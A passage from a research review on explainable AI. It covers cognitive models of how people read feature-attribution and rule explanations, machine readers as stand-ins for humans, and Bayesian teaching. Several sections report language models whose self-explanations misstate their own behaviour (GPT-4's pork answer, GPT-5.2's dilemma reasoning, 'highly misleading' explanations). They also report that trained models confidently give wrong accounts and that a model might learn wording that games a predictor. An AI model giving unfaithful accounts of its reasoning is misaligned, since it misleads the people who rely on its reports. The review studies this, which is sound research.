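| Importance chart visible | 37–39% | 22–35% | 18–37% | 3–7% |
| Never saw one | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The result in the bottom row was inevitable, because the other strategies need scores that these people never saw. The third row is more useful because it shows that between a fifth and a third of the people looking at an importance chart answered as if it weren't there. A designer who knew only that people shown importance charts were 65% accurate on wine might try to make the bars clearer, but that wouldn't help people who ignore them.

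When importance charts were visible, people who seemed to use the attribution sum were the most accurate. Rawshan and colleagues suggest tutorials that teach the more reliable strategies. These may help, but the researchers didn't assign strategies to people, and careful participants may have been more likely both to add up the bars and to answer correctly. If so, teaching the method to everyone else would help less than the comparison suggests.

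### Does CoAX beat simpler predictors?

To judge the fit, the researchers compared CoAX with three standard machine-learning methods: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method that copies the answer from the most similar practice cases, and a small neural network. Each learned the AI's labels from the 10 practice cases, and the researchers then adjusted its settings to match the participant's answers. The table gives two measures of fit, and lower is better for both:

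| | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour | Neural network | CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation: log-likelihood loss | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| No explanation: BIC | 27.7 | 26.7 | 27.7 | 26.0 |
| Importance: log-likelihood loss | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Importance: BIC | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.4 | 25.8 |
| Attributions: log-likelihood loss | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Attributions: BIC | 26.7 | 22.3 | 21.3 | 25.7 |

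The log-likelihood loss measures how much probability a model assigned to the answers people actually gave. A coin toss scores 0.69. With attributions, CoAX scored 0.31, which means it typically assigned a person's answer a probability of 73%, compared with 65% for the neural network. On this measure, CoAX is clearly the best in all three conditions.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) also penalises a model for its free parameters, the numbers that researchers adjust to make it fit:

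BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of free parameters, n is the number of answers and L is the probability of those answers under the best-fitting version of the model. Evans (2019), in *Assessing the practical differences between model selection methods*, explains that a penalty of this kind is necessary because a flexible model can fit the noise in a sample, and may match the data better than a simpler model that is closer to the truth. With 18 answers, each parameter adds 2.9 points to the penalty, so adding one improves the model's score only if it makes the person's answers more than four times as probable.

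When participants can see attributions, the neural network has a better (lower) BIC than CoAX, at 21.3 against 25.7, although Rawshan and colleagues' table marks CoAX's figure as the best. It's unclear how much this matters, because CoAX's score depends on how many parameters are counted. The published numbers imply a penalty for about five, but the appendix lists only three for the attribution sum. With three, CoAX would score about 19.8, which is better than the neural network. The neural network has far more parameters than CoAX, but it learns them from the AI's labels rather than the participant's answers, so its penalty covers only two settings.

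More worryingly, CoAX scores worse on average than guessing in all three conditions. By the same formula, a model that gives every answer a probability of 50% scores 25.0, with no penalty because it has no parameters. CoAX may still describe some individuals well, but 18 answers are too few to justify its extra parameters for the average participant.

However, BIC's penalty counts parameters and, as Evans notes, ignores how much flexibility each one adds. The penalty could therefore be too harsh. It could also be too lenient, since the count doesn't obviously include the freedom to choose among several strategies.

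That freedom also makes the strategy shares uncertain. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* reports a check called model recovery, in which researchers simulate data from each candidate model, fit all the candidates to those data and count how often the model that generated them fits best. In that study, which compared six models, the generating model fit best every time. Rawshan and colleagues report no such check, so some of the people they classified as using salient features may have used sensitive ones. Their fitted parameters are doubtful too. Their appendix reports a standard deviation of over 30 for α, which is impossible if all the values lay between 1 and 40, the range they say they searched.

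### A correlation of 0.988

CoAX looks much better when it predicts groups. The researchers simulated 50 virtual participants for each type of explanation, with the same mix of strategies as the real ones. The average accuracies of virtual and real participants had a correlation of 0.988. (The averages in the appendix give a slightly lower figure, around 0.95.)

The correlation doesn't show how well CoAX would predict a new group, because the virtual participants' strategies and parameters came from the same people whose averages they then reproduced. The large gap between visible attributions and everything else also makes a high correlation easy to achieve. Finally, a correlation is unaffected by constant errors, and on the income data virtual participants scored between 3 and 8 percentage points below real ones in every condition.

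Rawshan and colleagues also ran experiments with only virtual participants. They varied the number of practice cases from 1 to 13 and the number of features from 1 to 9, and compared four ways of calculating the attributions. More practice helped when the explanation was hidden, but made no difference to virtual participants who could see attributions. On the wine data, extra features lowered accuracy without an explanation and raised it with attributions. Input Gradients was the least helpful of the four attribution methods.

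Nobody has yet checked these results with people, and the researchers present them as hypotheses. The experiment on the number of features is the weakest because it assumes that people looking at nine features would use the same mix of strategies as people looking at five. With nine, they might well give up on adding the bars and look only at the longest.

### Weights or rules?

CoXAM addresses an older dispute about whether people understand an AI better through numbers or through if-then rules. Rawshan and colleagues review the evidence and find that neither format is better overall. In one study, rules improved people's predictions and reduced their effort. Hase and Bansal found LIME's weights more helpful than rules, but decision trees did better than weights in a large comparison.

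CoXAM's explanations are global, unlike the charts in the CoAX study, so the same one applies to every case. With weights, the reader multiplies each feature by a fixed number, adds up the results and answers "Type 2" if the total is above zero. With rules, she starts at the top of a decision tree and turns left or right at each threshold, such as an alcohol content of 11%.

The researchers again began by listening to people, this time 24 undergraduates, think aloud. Some students did rough arithmetic to predict an output from weights, while others instead remembered that, for example, high alcohol counts strongly towards Type 2. The students followed the tree when they used rules.

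In the counterfactual task, students had to change one feature just enough to reverse the AI's decision. With weights, they either calculated the change or estimated it from their impression of which features mattered. With rules, they moved a feature across one of the tree's thresholds. With either explanation, some repeated a change they had made earlier.

### One memory for both

CoXAM stores weights and rules in the same memory, so a single simulated person can learn both. Its memory comes from ACT-R, a long-established computational theory of the mind, and holds small facts called chunks, such as "alcohol: weight 50". A chunk's activation is:

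A = ln(Σ Δtⱼ^−0.5) − mismatches + noise

The sum runs over every time the person has used the chunk. If the person used it once, 100 seconds ago, the first term is ln(0.1), or −2.3. Two more uses, 64 and 16 seconds ago, would raise it to −0.7. Mismatches are details of the chunk that differ from what the person is trying to recall. As in CoAX, retrieval fails below a threshold.

This suggests why trees are hard to remember. Weights take one chunk per feature, and a reader who forgets one can still add up the rest. At each branching point in a tree, she has to recall which feature to check, the threshold and where each branch leads, and at the end she has to recall the label. A path with three branching points needs 10 retrievals in a row to succeed. If each succeeds 95% of the time, all 10 succeed on about 60% of attempts.

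### Accuracy against time

Once the simulated person has some evidence, CoXAM uses a drift-diffusion model to turn it into an answer. In this model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. A more distant boundary makes the person slower but more accurate:

P = σ(2ae/ν²) and T = (a/|e|) tanh(a|e|/ν²)

P is the probability of the answer that positive evidence favours, T is the expected time, a is the distance to the boundary, e is the strength of the evidence and ν is the amount of noise. For weights, e depends on how much the features agree. If three features contribute 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, their total is 0.4. Dividing this by the sum of their absolute values, 1.0, gives e = 0.4.

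How far away should the boundary be, and which strategy should the person use? CoXAM answers both questions with computational rationality. Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes (2022), in *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction*, describe its core assumption as being that users do what is best for them, given the limits of their minds and their experience of the task. In CoXAM, the value of a strategy is:

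V = probability of being right − γ × expected time

The parameter γ is the cost of time. In the example, with ν = 1 and evidence that points to the right answer, the values are:

| Distance to boundary | Probability of being right | Time | Value if γ = 0.02 | Value if γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 3.3 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

People do better with the distant boundary if they are patient and with the near boundary if they are in a hurry. The full model adds one second for each item they read and two seconds for each sum they work out.

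The idea also applies outside explanations. *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults* uses the same kind of formula, payoff minus weighted cost, to model how 122 people chose between gambles. Finding the best strategy can itself take a great deal of computation, a well-known difficulty that *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* discusses. A hurried officer, for example, can't calculate the value of every possible way of reading a tree before she starts.

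CoXAM gets around this by training a neural network to pick a strategy for each new case. The network learns by trial and error on four other datasets which strategies tend to work well. This is a reasonable substitute for experience, but Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that four datasets are a limited sample of what people have learned in their lives. The network is also a black box itself, so we can see which strategy it picks and what the strategy does, but not why it picked it.

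### Wine and mushrooms

The main study involved 340 people recruited online, after another 300 had failed a comprehension check. They worked with data about either wine or mushrooms, with six features each, and saw weights, rules or a hybrid in which each case came with one or the other at random. Each person predicted the AI's output on 40 cases and then tried to reverse its decision on 40 more. The explanation was visible for half of the cases. (Rawshan and colleagues count 27,600 trials, although 340 people with 80 cases each would make 27,200.)

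The clearest differences between rules and weights were:

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output, mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the output, wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the decision, wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

On the mushroom data, participants were not significantly better at reversing decisions with one kind of explanation than with another. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules suited the mushrooms because mushroom features don't combine in a simple additive way, and because the mushroom decision tree was slightly smaller.

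Hiding the explanation lowered the accuracy of people with rules from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine, but made no significant difference to people with weights or the hybrid. This fits CoXAM's account of memory. A bank that wants its officers to understand its model without constantly looking at the explanation may therefore do better with weights, at least when the model is roughly additive. If the officers can keep the explanation in front of them, a tree may be better. Larger trees and longer lists of weights made no significant difference, but the largest tree had only three levels.

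People were much worse at reversing decisions than at predicting them. Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to the harder reasoning involved, but CoXAM's simulations suggest another cause. The researchers chose cases so that the explanation agreed with the AI on 90% of them, but this didn't guarantee agreement after someone changed a feature. When simulated participants moved a wine across one of the tree's thresholds, they reversed the tree's answer 61% of the time but the AI's answer only 33%. So a person could read the tree correctly and still fail to reverse the AI's decision, because the tree often disagreed with the AI after the change. The instruction to change the feature "just enough" made this worse by encouraging people to stop just past the tree's threshold.

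### Does CoXAM fit people?

CoXAM closely reproduced people's average accuracies in the prediction task. Across 12 conditions, the correlation with people was 0.91 and the typical error was 1.8 percentage points. As with CoAX, however, the simulated participants' parameters were fitted to the same people.

For individuals, CoXAM typically gave the participant's actual answer a probability of about 60%, which is not much better than guessing. Still, it had a better BIC than guessing in every condition, and a better BIC than the machine-learning baselines except for people who had rules for mushrooms. For those people, a predictor that followed the tree and allowed for some random mistakes had a BIC of 47.1, against CoXAM's 52.5 (lower is better). CoXAM's detailed theory of memory and timing therefore added nothing to the assumption that they usually read the tree correctly.

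The evidence for the counterfactual task is weaker. CoXAM's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with people's average accuracy, and the typical error was 5.5 points. CoXAM was also tested on predicting which feature a person would change. It was compared with a model in which people pick features in proportion to each feature's overall importance to the AI. Rawshan and colleagues report a better BIC for CoXAM in all six comparisons, but their figures leave out the penalty for its three fitted parameters. With the penalty included, CoXAM has the better BIC in only two.

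CoXAM's account of why people succeed or fail also comes from the simulations. For wine, simulated participants who relied on impressions of the weights were right 73% of the time, and those who did arithmetic were right 48% of the time. For mushrooms, arithmetic was better, at 63% against 53%. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that participants can identify the more successful strategy and use it, but nobody asked the 340 participants which strategy they used. The tutorial had also suggested a "possible shortcut", which was to focus on the features with the largest contributions and see whether their values were very high or low. This is close to the impression-based strategy, so some people may have used that strategy because of the tutorial.

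### Readers without opinions

Both models describe lay readers of small tables. The researchers drew the strategies from students and fitted only those strategies to the later participants, who were older and more varied. An experienced loan officer might use a strategy that no student thought of. For example, Rawshan and colleagues expected some people to recall cases with similar signed attributions. None of their 20 students did, but the researchers suggest that experts might.

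Hiding the meaning of the labels removed another important influence, belief projection, because someone choosing between "Type 1" and "Type 2" has little reason to expect the AI to agree with her. Neither CoAX nor CoXAM represents a reader's prior expectations. One could perhaps add them as remembered cases from before she encountered the model, but nobody has tested this.

Yang and colleagues' theory does include such expectations. Its single equation could in principle apply to any explanation that people can compare with one of their own, including explanations of tables, but they left that for future work. CoAX and CoXAM can simulate learning, forgetting and the use of an explanation that is no longer visible, but each new kind of explanation needs its own strategies, and finding them means interviewing more people.

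The theories also differ greatly in their number of free parameters. Yang and colleagues fit one parameter for everybody. The 2026 models need three or more for each participant, and CoAX also needs a choice of strategy. Fitting each participant separately lets these models represent two officers who read the same chart differently.

But so far, Rawshan and colleagues have only fitted individuals' answers, not predicted them. Yang and colleagues tested their theory on pictures they had left out of the fitting. Rawshan and colleagues could test CoAX in a similar way without new participants, because everyone in its main study did two sessions. They could fit the model to each person's first session and check whether it predicts the second better than a coin toss or a neural network does.

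## Can a machine stand in for the human reader?

Rawshan and colleagues needed more than 700 participants to build and test CoAX and CoXAM. Having a machine read each explanation and predict the AI's behaviour is much cheaper.

Replacing human readers with a machine saves more labour as the number of predictions grows. Mayne and colleagues tested the explanations of 18 language models on 7,000 altered cases each, which required 126,000 predictions with explanations and another 126,000 without. The 28 volunteers in Hong and Roth's study made about 25 predictions each per phase. At that rate, Mayne and colleagues would have needed about 5,000 volunteers.

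Researchers can either train a small program to predict an AI from its explanations, or ask an existing language model to do it.

### Programs that learn to use an explanation

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, took the first approach, which they call SimEvals. They train an ordinary machine-learning model, which they call an "agent", on the same information a participant would see. To test the bank's importance chart, researchers would train one agent to predict the bank's decisions from files with charts, and another to predict them from files alone. If both did equally well on new files, the bank might decide not to pay for a user study of the chart.

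They compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was Hase and Bansal's forward test. In the second, people judged whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. In the third, they judged whether a model's training data contained a certain error: for a tenth of the high earners, the researchers had replaced the person's age with the average, 38. The table leaves out one method whose results were close to SHAP's:

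| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Would the output rise? | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Find the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | None | 67% | 41% |

When one explanation helped the agents much more than another, it also helped people more. LIME did best in the second task because its simple formula describes the model near the case in question, so the sign of a feature's weight is almost enough to give the answer. A SHAP score only compares the case with an average one.

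But people were far less accurate than the agents. Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against treating an agent's accuracy as a measure of how useful an explanation is to people, and against relying on small differences between agents.

People with SHAP scores even did worse than a coin toss, at 41% with a margin of error of 6 points. Perhaps some of them took a positive score to mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. An agent wouldn't keep making this mistake, because its training would correct it. But the evidence is weak, because each group had only 20 people and those with SHAP scores didn't do significantly worse than those without an explanation.

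*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared SimEvals with an earlier user study of fraud detection. Neither found a significant difference between three explanation methods. Their agreement is weak support for SimEvals, because small samples limited what the comparison could detect, and two tests can easily agree when neither finds a difference.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concluded that simulations couldn't yet replace people, partly because cognitive biases also affect human decisions. It called for better models of human thinking. CoAX, one such model, gave people's actual answers a higher probability than programs trained only on the AI's labels did.

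### Eagles and penguins

A language model can read an explanation in words without any special training. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used this ability to evaluate models' explanations of their own answers. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model would also say penguins can fly. If the model says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader. Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which an explanation lets readers correctly infer a model's answers to altered questions, such as whether penguins can fly.

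To measure it, they have language models write altered questions that are relevant to the explanation. A reader then decides which answer the explanation implies for each question, or that it doesn't imply one. The main score ignores the questions without an implied answer:

precision = correct inferences / questions with an implied answer

Suppose a language model writes ten altered versions of our applicant's file, and the remark about her income implies a decision for six of them. If the bank's model makes the implied decision in five of those six, precision is 5/6, or about 0.83. A second score, generality, is higher when those six files differ more from one another.

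On general-knowledge questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision between 77% and 84%. In one failure, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Precision was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations.

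These figures don't show whether the explanations helped, because the study had no baseline without them. Someone who knew only GPT-4's original answer might have guessed many of its other answers correctly.

People did the reading for the general-knowledge questions. For a second task, which was to choose the better of two replies to an online post, GPT-4 took their place. Chen, Zhong and colleagues justified this by measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

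| | General knowledge | Online replies |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 and a person | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5 and a person | 0.34 | 0.06 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but those people had an unusually narrow task. After getting at least 9 of 11 questions right in a qualifying test, they judged whether an explanation logically implied an answer, following the explanation's content wherever it was relevant. A rejected applicant reading a letter from her bank doesn't follow such rules, and may rely more on what she already thinks of banks. GPT-4 could therefore replace trained annotators in judging logical implication, which is easier than replacing ordinary readers. People also agreed so little about the online replies that their level of agreement was easy to match.

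### How much do self-explanations help a machine?

Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline, a prediction made without the explanation. A predictor model sees one profile (a patient's, for example), the explained model's answer for it, and a second profile. It then predicts the explained model's answer for the second profile, once without the explanation and once with it. The second profile is a real record that differs from the first in at most two features, so the test avoids the unnatural cases that a program might invent.

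Because an accurate predictor has little room to improve, they divide the simulatability gain by the largest gain possible, and call the result the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest of the 18 models, explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors from 65.73% to 69.51%. The predictors made about 11% fewer errors, which is an NSG of 11%. For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 70.37% to 81.19%, an NSG of 37%. The other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had NSGs between these two. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models had higher NSGs, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

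No explanation could bring the NSG to 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. A predictor that knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would reach 78%. The measured NSG was 36%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

The averages also hide failures. NSG was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Gemma 3 12B's explanations had an NSG of −30% on the dilemmas, so they increased the predictors' errors. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

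In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. A careful human reader of the explanation would probably have made the same wrong prediction as the machines, that GPT-5.2 would let the car continue into the women.

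### Where the gain comes from

Mayne and colleagues checked whether a model's own explanations are special by replacing them with explanations from other models that had given the same answer:

| Explained models | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

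The models' own explanations were better in all five families, and the researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the table also shows that around 90% of the benefit doesn't depend on such knowledge. An outsider who saw only the question and the answer could write an explanation nearly as useful, presumably because most models consider similar things when they judge, say, who has diabetes.

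Some of the benefit also came from correcting an error that the predictors made but people may not. When the explained model gave the same answer to both profiles, the predictors wrongly expected a different answer in 17% to 39% of cases. Explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%. Many of Hong and Roth's participants assumed that the robot would repeat its answer, so explanations couldn't help them in this way.

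Explanations helped stronger predictors less, raising the accuracy of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the three weaker predictors. The difference remains after normalising, since the same figures give an NSG of about 23% for the two stronger predictors and 33% to 36% for the others. The score therefore depends on the reader as well as the explanation.

### Explaining unexpected behaviour

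Short profiles with yes-or-no answers are much tidier than most conversations with a chatbot. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find harder cases:

1. A target model responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. An investigator, the language model Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that recurs across the responses.
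3. The investigator edits the prompt, generates new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments.
4. A judge model checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

An investigation costs about $2, not counting the cost of running the target model. In one, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range, typically as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

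The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the frequency had changed by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed by at most 15. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools that interpret the target model's activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text:

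- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label.

None of the tools helped. Opus had an 81.4% chance of rating a random true claim above a random false one when it used the conversation alone, and between 80.8% and 81.2% with the tools. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 79.3% to 65.4% when it used the natural-language autoencoder.

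The tools' outputs often mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs included the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. Outputs were sometimes misleading. In one case, Gemma had to supply the name of a channel on the streaming site Twitch and used "xqc", copied from the settings of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the setting would make no difference.

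This is good evidence that the tools add little for a reader as capable as Opus, at least for behaviour that an edit to the prompt can explain. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk. The results also don't settle whether the tools would help a person. A person who skims a long conversation misses clues that Opus finds, so a tool has more to add, but they may also be worse than Opus at ignoring irrelevant output.

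### Training explanations for a machine reader

If a machine can score explanations, developers can train a model to write ones that score well. Chen, Zhong and colleagues suggested this in 2023, and Mayne and colleagues suggest using NSG this way.

Hase and Potts (2026) tried a version of the idea in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method brought a 35-percentage-point improvement when the question contained a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, but only a 2-point improvement on ordinary benchmark questions. A planted hint is an easy case because there is one obvious influence to mention.

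Karvonen and colleagues instead trained two models to reproduce the explanations that CHIVE's investigator had written about their behaviour. They then gave the models' explanations of new cases to five predictors, ranging from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. Explanations that the models wrote before this training didn't help any of the predictors. The researchers suggest that their result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues because unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations is harder to explain than decisions about tabular data.

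After the training, the explanations helped the weakest predictors and hurt the strongest. The trained models confidently named specific edits that would change their behaviour, and were often wrong. A strong predictor could already judge most cases well from the conversation, so it had more accuracy to lose by believing these claims.

A developer who tested these explanations only on a weak predictor would have concluded that the training worked. Nobody knows which predictor people most resemble. They may lack Opus's ability to judge a case from the conversation alone, but they are easily impressed by explanations. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised participants' confidence far more than their accuracy.

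A model trained directly on a predictor's score might learn to use wording that influences that predictor but means little to anyone else. The experiment doesn't test whether this happens, because the models learned from the investigator's reports and not from a predictor's score.

The researchers had more success when they trained models just to answer whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. On new conversations, the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well as the first model did, so the researchers, unlike Mayne and colleagues, found no sign of privileged self-knowledge. The two results may be compatible, since Mayne and colleagues studied explanations from models without this training, while the researchers tested yes-or-no predictions after it.

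### Reasoning against highlighted sentences

Machine readers also make it cheap to compare different kinds of explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini, acting as the judge, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Some of the explanations were the models' own. Others came from an attribution method, which identified the most influential sentence or word. The researchers inserted these into a fixed template or had another language model rewrite them more fluently. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three models:

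| Explanation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning before its answer | +21.5 |
| Most influential sentence | +13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.6 |
| The model's justification after its answer | +3.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | +2.1 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 |

Both Chen, Zhong and colleagues, and Hong and Roth, had found no clear difference between reasoning and later justifications. The large difference here may have more to do with the passages than with the models. In one of the paper's examples, the judge had to predict a model's answer to a question about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, and first guessed a date. In its reasoning, the model had noted that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which practically answered the new question. After seeing this, the judge correctly predicted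 that the model would give no answer. If this was common, much of the gain came from showing the judge what the passage contained.

Another test supports this suspicion. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of the model's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama 3.

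The table also shows that the judge's gain depends on more than how much information an explanation contains. Adding influential words to the sentence reduced the gain from 13.8 to 8.6 points, although the judge could have ignored them. An ideal agent like the one Guo and colleagues describe would never do worse with extra information.

The paper also tested a second kind of machine reader, a small "student" model that learned from a larger model's answers and explanations. The student's results broadly matched the judge's for reasoning, but the two were weakly or even negatively correlated for attributions in templates. Each correlation is based on only three models, so the exact values mean little, but the choice of machine reader could evidently change a researcher's conclusions.

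### Do machine readers resemble people?

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of test to people and to two language models, a weaker judge and a stronger one. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge, about 15 for the stronger judge and 2 for people.

The gap is partly an artefact, because the judges' figures cover explanations by three models and people's cover only those by GPT-4. Some of the judges' improvement probably also came from abstaining less often. When the altered question included background facts, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, while people were right 76% of the time. Still, anyone who had seen only the judges' results would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

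The judge and the participants made the same prediction about 60% of the time, both without explanations (60.1%) and with them (59.1%). That is not much more than the 53% expected if the judge had been as accurate as the participants, at about 61%, and had made its mistakes independently of theirs. The judge's agreement with people should be compared with how often two people agree with each other. The judge would be almost as good a stand-in as another person if two people agreed on 65% of the questions, but a poor one if they agreed on 90%.

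There are several reasons to expect a language model to differ from a human reader. It may know more about the subject than most people, and it doesn't get bored. It may also share tendencies with the model it is predicting, because developers train language models on similar texts and with similar methods. If it assumes that the other model will answer as it would itself, it may be right more often than a person who makes the same assumption. Mayne and colleagues noticed that their Gemma predictor seemed to favour explanations by Gemma models. However, their two OpenAI predictors didn't favour the GPT-5 models, and Gemini 3 Flash seemed to benefit relatively little from explanations by Gemini models.

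The format of the explanation matters too. Larger patches of colour on long words apparently misled Schuff and colleagues' participants, but they can't mislead a language model that receives the heat map's scores as numbers.

### Information and interpretation

The information in an explanation and what a person takes from it are therefore separate things to measure. The agent given LIME explanations was 100% accurate, so the explanations contained enough information to judge whether an output would rise. People were right 69% of the time, so many of them failed to extract that information. People can also read things into an explanation that it doesn't contain, as when they took a word's length as a sign of its importance.

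Machine readers are better suited to measuring the information in an explanation. If a program predicts an AI no better with an explanation than without it, even after thousands of examples, that is a reason to doubt the explanation. But it isn't conclusive, because an explanation that adds nothing for a program with the whole file may still help a busy loan officer.

A more capable machine isn't necessarily a better substitute for a person. As machines improve, they can work out more without the explanation, so it helps them less. This happened with the stronger predictors in the studies by Mayne and colleagues and by Hong and Roth. A good substitute would have to share people's limitations and make the same mistakes.

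One way to build a stand-in for the human reader is to train a machine on people's answers instead of the AI's. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT this way to predict when one answer from a language model would change people's expectations about another. A similar program for explanations would learn from what people predicted after reading them. Training it would still require user studies, and researchers would have to test it on new people and new kinds of explanation before relying on it.

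Existing language models also need a stricter test than matching people's average accuracy, because a model could match it while benefiting from completely different explanations. Researchers should give people and models the same explanations and the same altered questions, require an answer to every question, and check whether the explanations that change people's predictions also change the models'.

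## Can a model of the reader be used to choose better explanations?

A reader model predicts what a person will conclude from an explanation. A designer starts with the correct conclusion, because she already knows what the AI did, and wants the explanation most likely to lead a reader to it. With an accurate reader model, she could score thousands of candidate explanations before showing any to a person.

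### Bayesian teaching

Bayesian teaching, which Yang and colleagues tested on people in 2021, treats an explanation as a lesson. The AI's answer is what the teacher wants to get across, and the explanation is the teaching material. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, give the general rule, which in simplified notation is:

P(choose e) = P(reader concludes c | e) P(e) / Σ P(reader concludes c | e′) P(e′)

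Here c is the AI's answer, e is one candidate explanation, and the sum runs over all the candidates. P(e) is a prior preference for certain kinds of explanation, such as short ones.

Take the picture that the AI labelled "quill" and most people would label "toaster". According to the similarity-based theory, one map would lead a reader to "quill" with probability 0.84. Suppose that two other maps would do so with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40:

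| Map | Reader concludes "quill" | Chosen, with equal priors | Chosen, if map A has half the prior of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 47% | 31% |
| B | 0.55 | 31% | 40% |
| C | 0.40 | 22% | 29% |

With equal priors, the 47% for map A is 0.84 divided by the total of 1.79. Choosing in proportion like this improves surprisingly little on choosing at random. The reader would reach the right answer 65% of the time on average, compared with 60% for a map picked at random and 84% if the teacher always used map A. In their experiment, Yang and colleagues instead accepted only explanations that scored above 0.8.

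### Barns, flagpoles and lungs

Participants in the 2021 experiment saw 150 pictures and predicted which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", a version of ResNet-50 had given each one. The model mislabelled 100 of them. A full explanation consisted of saliency maps and four example photographs, two from each category.

The reader model chose the examples. It was nearly a copy of the classifier, and it used the classifier's own internal description of each picture to calculate how well the picture fitted the examples:

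P(reader concludes "barn") = fit with barns / (fit with barns + fit with flagpoles)

Each picture had about 100 billion possible sets of four examples, so the researchers searched roughly a million of them. For comparison, other participants saw examples whose scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, many of which should therefore have been misleading.

The table compares 76 people who saw only the picture and the two labels with 66 who also saw the chosen examples and the maps:

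| Correct predictions | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

At these rates, the explanations improve predictions overall only if the classifier is wrong more than about 36% of the time.
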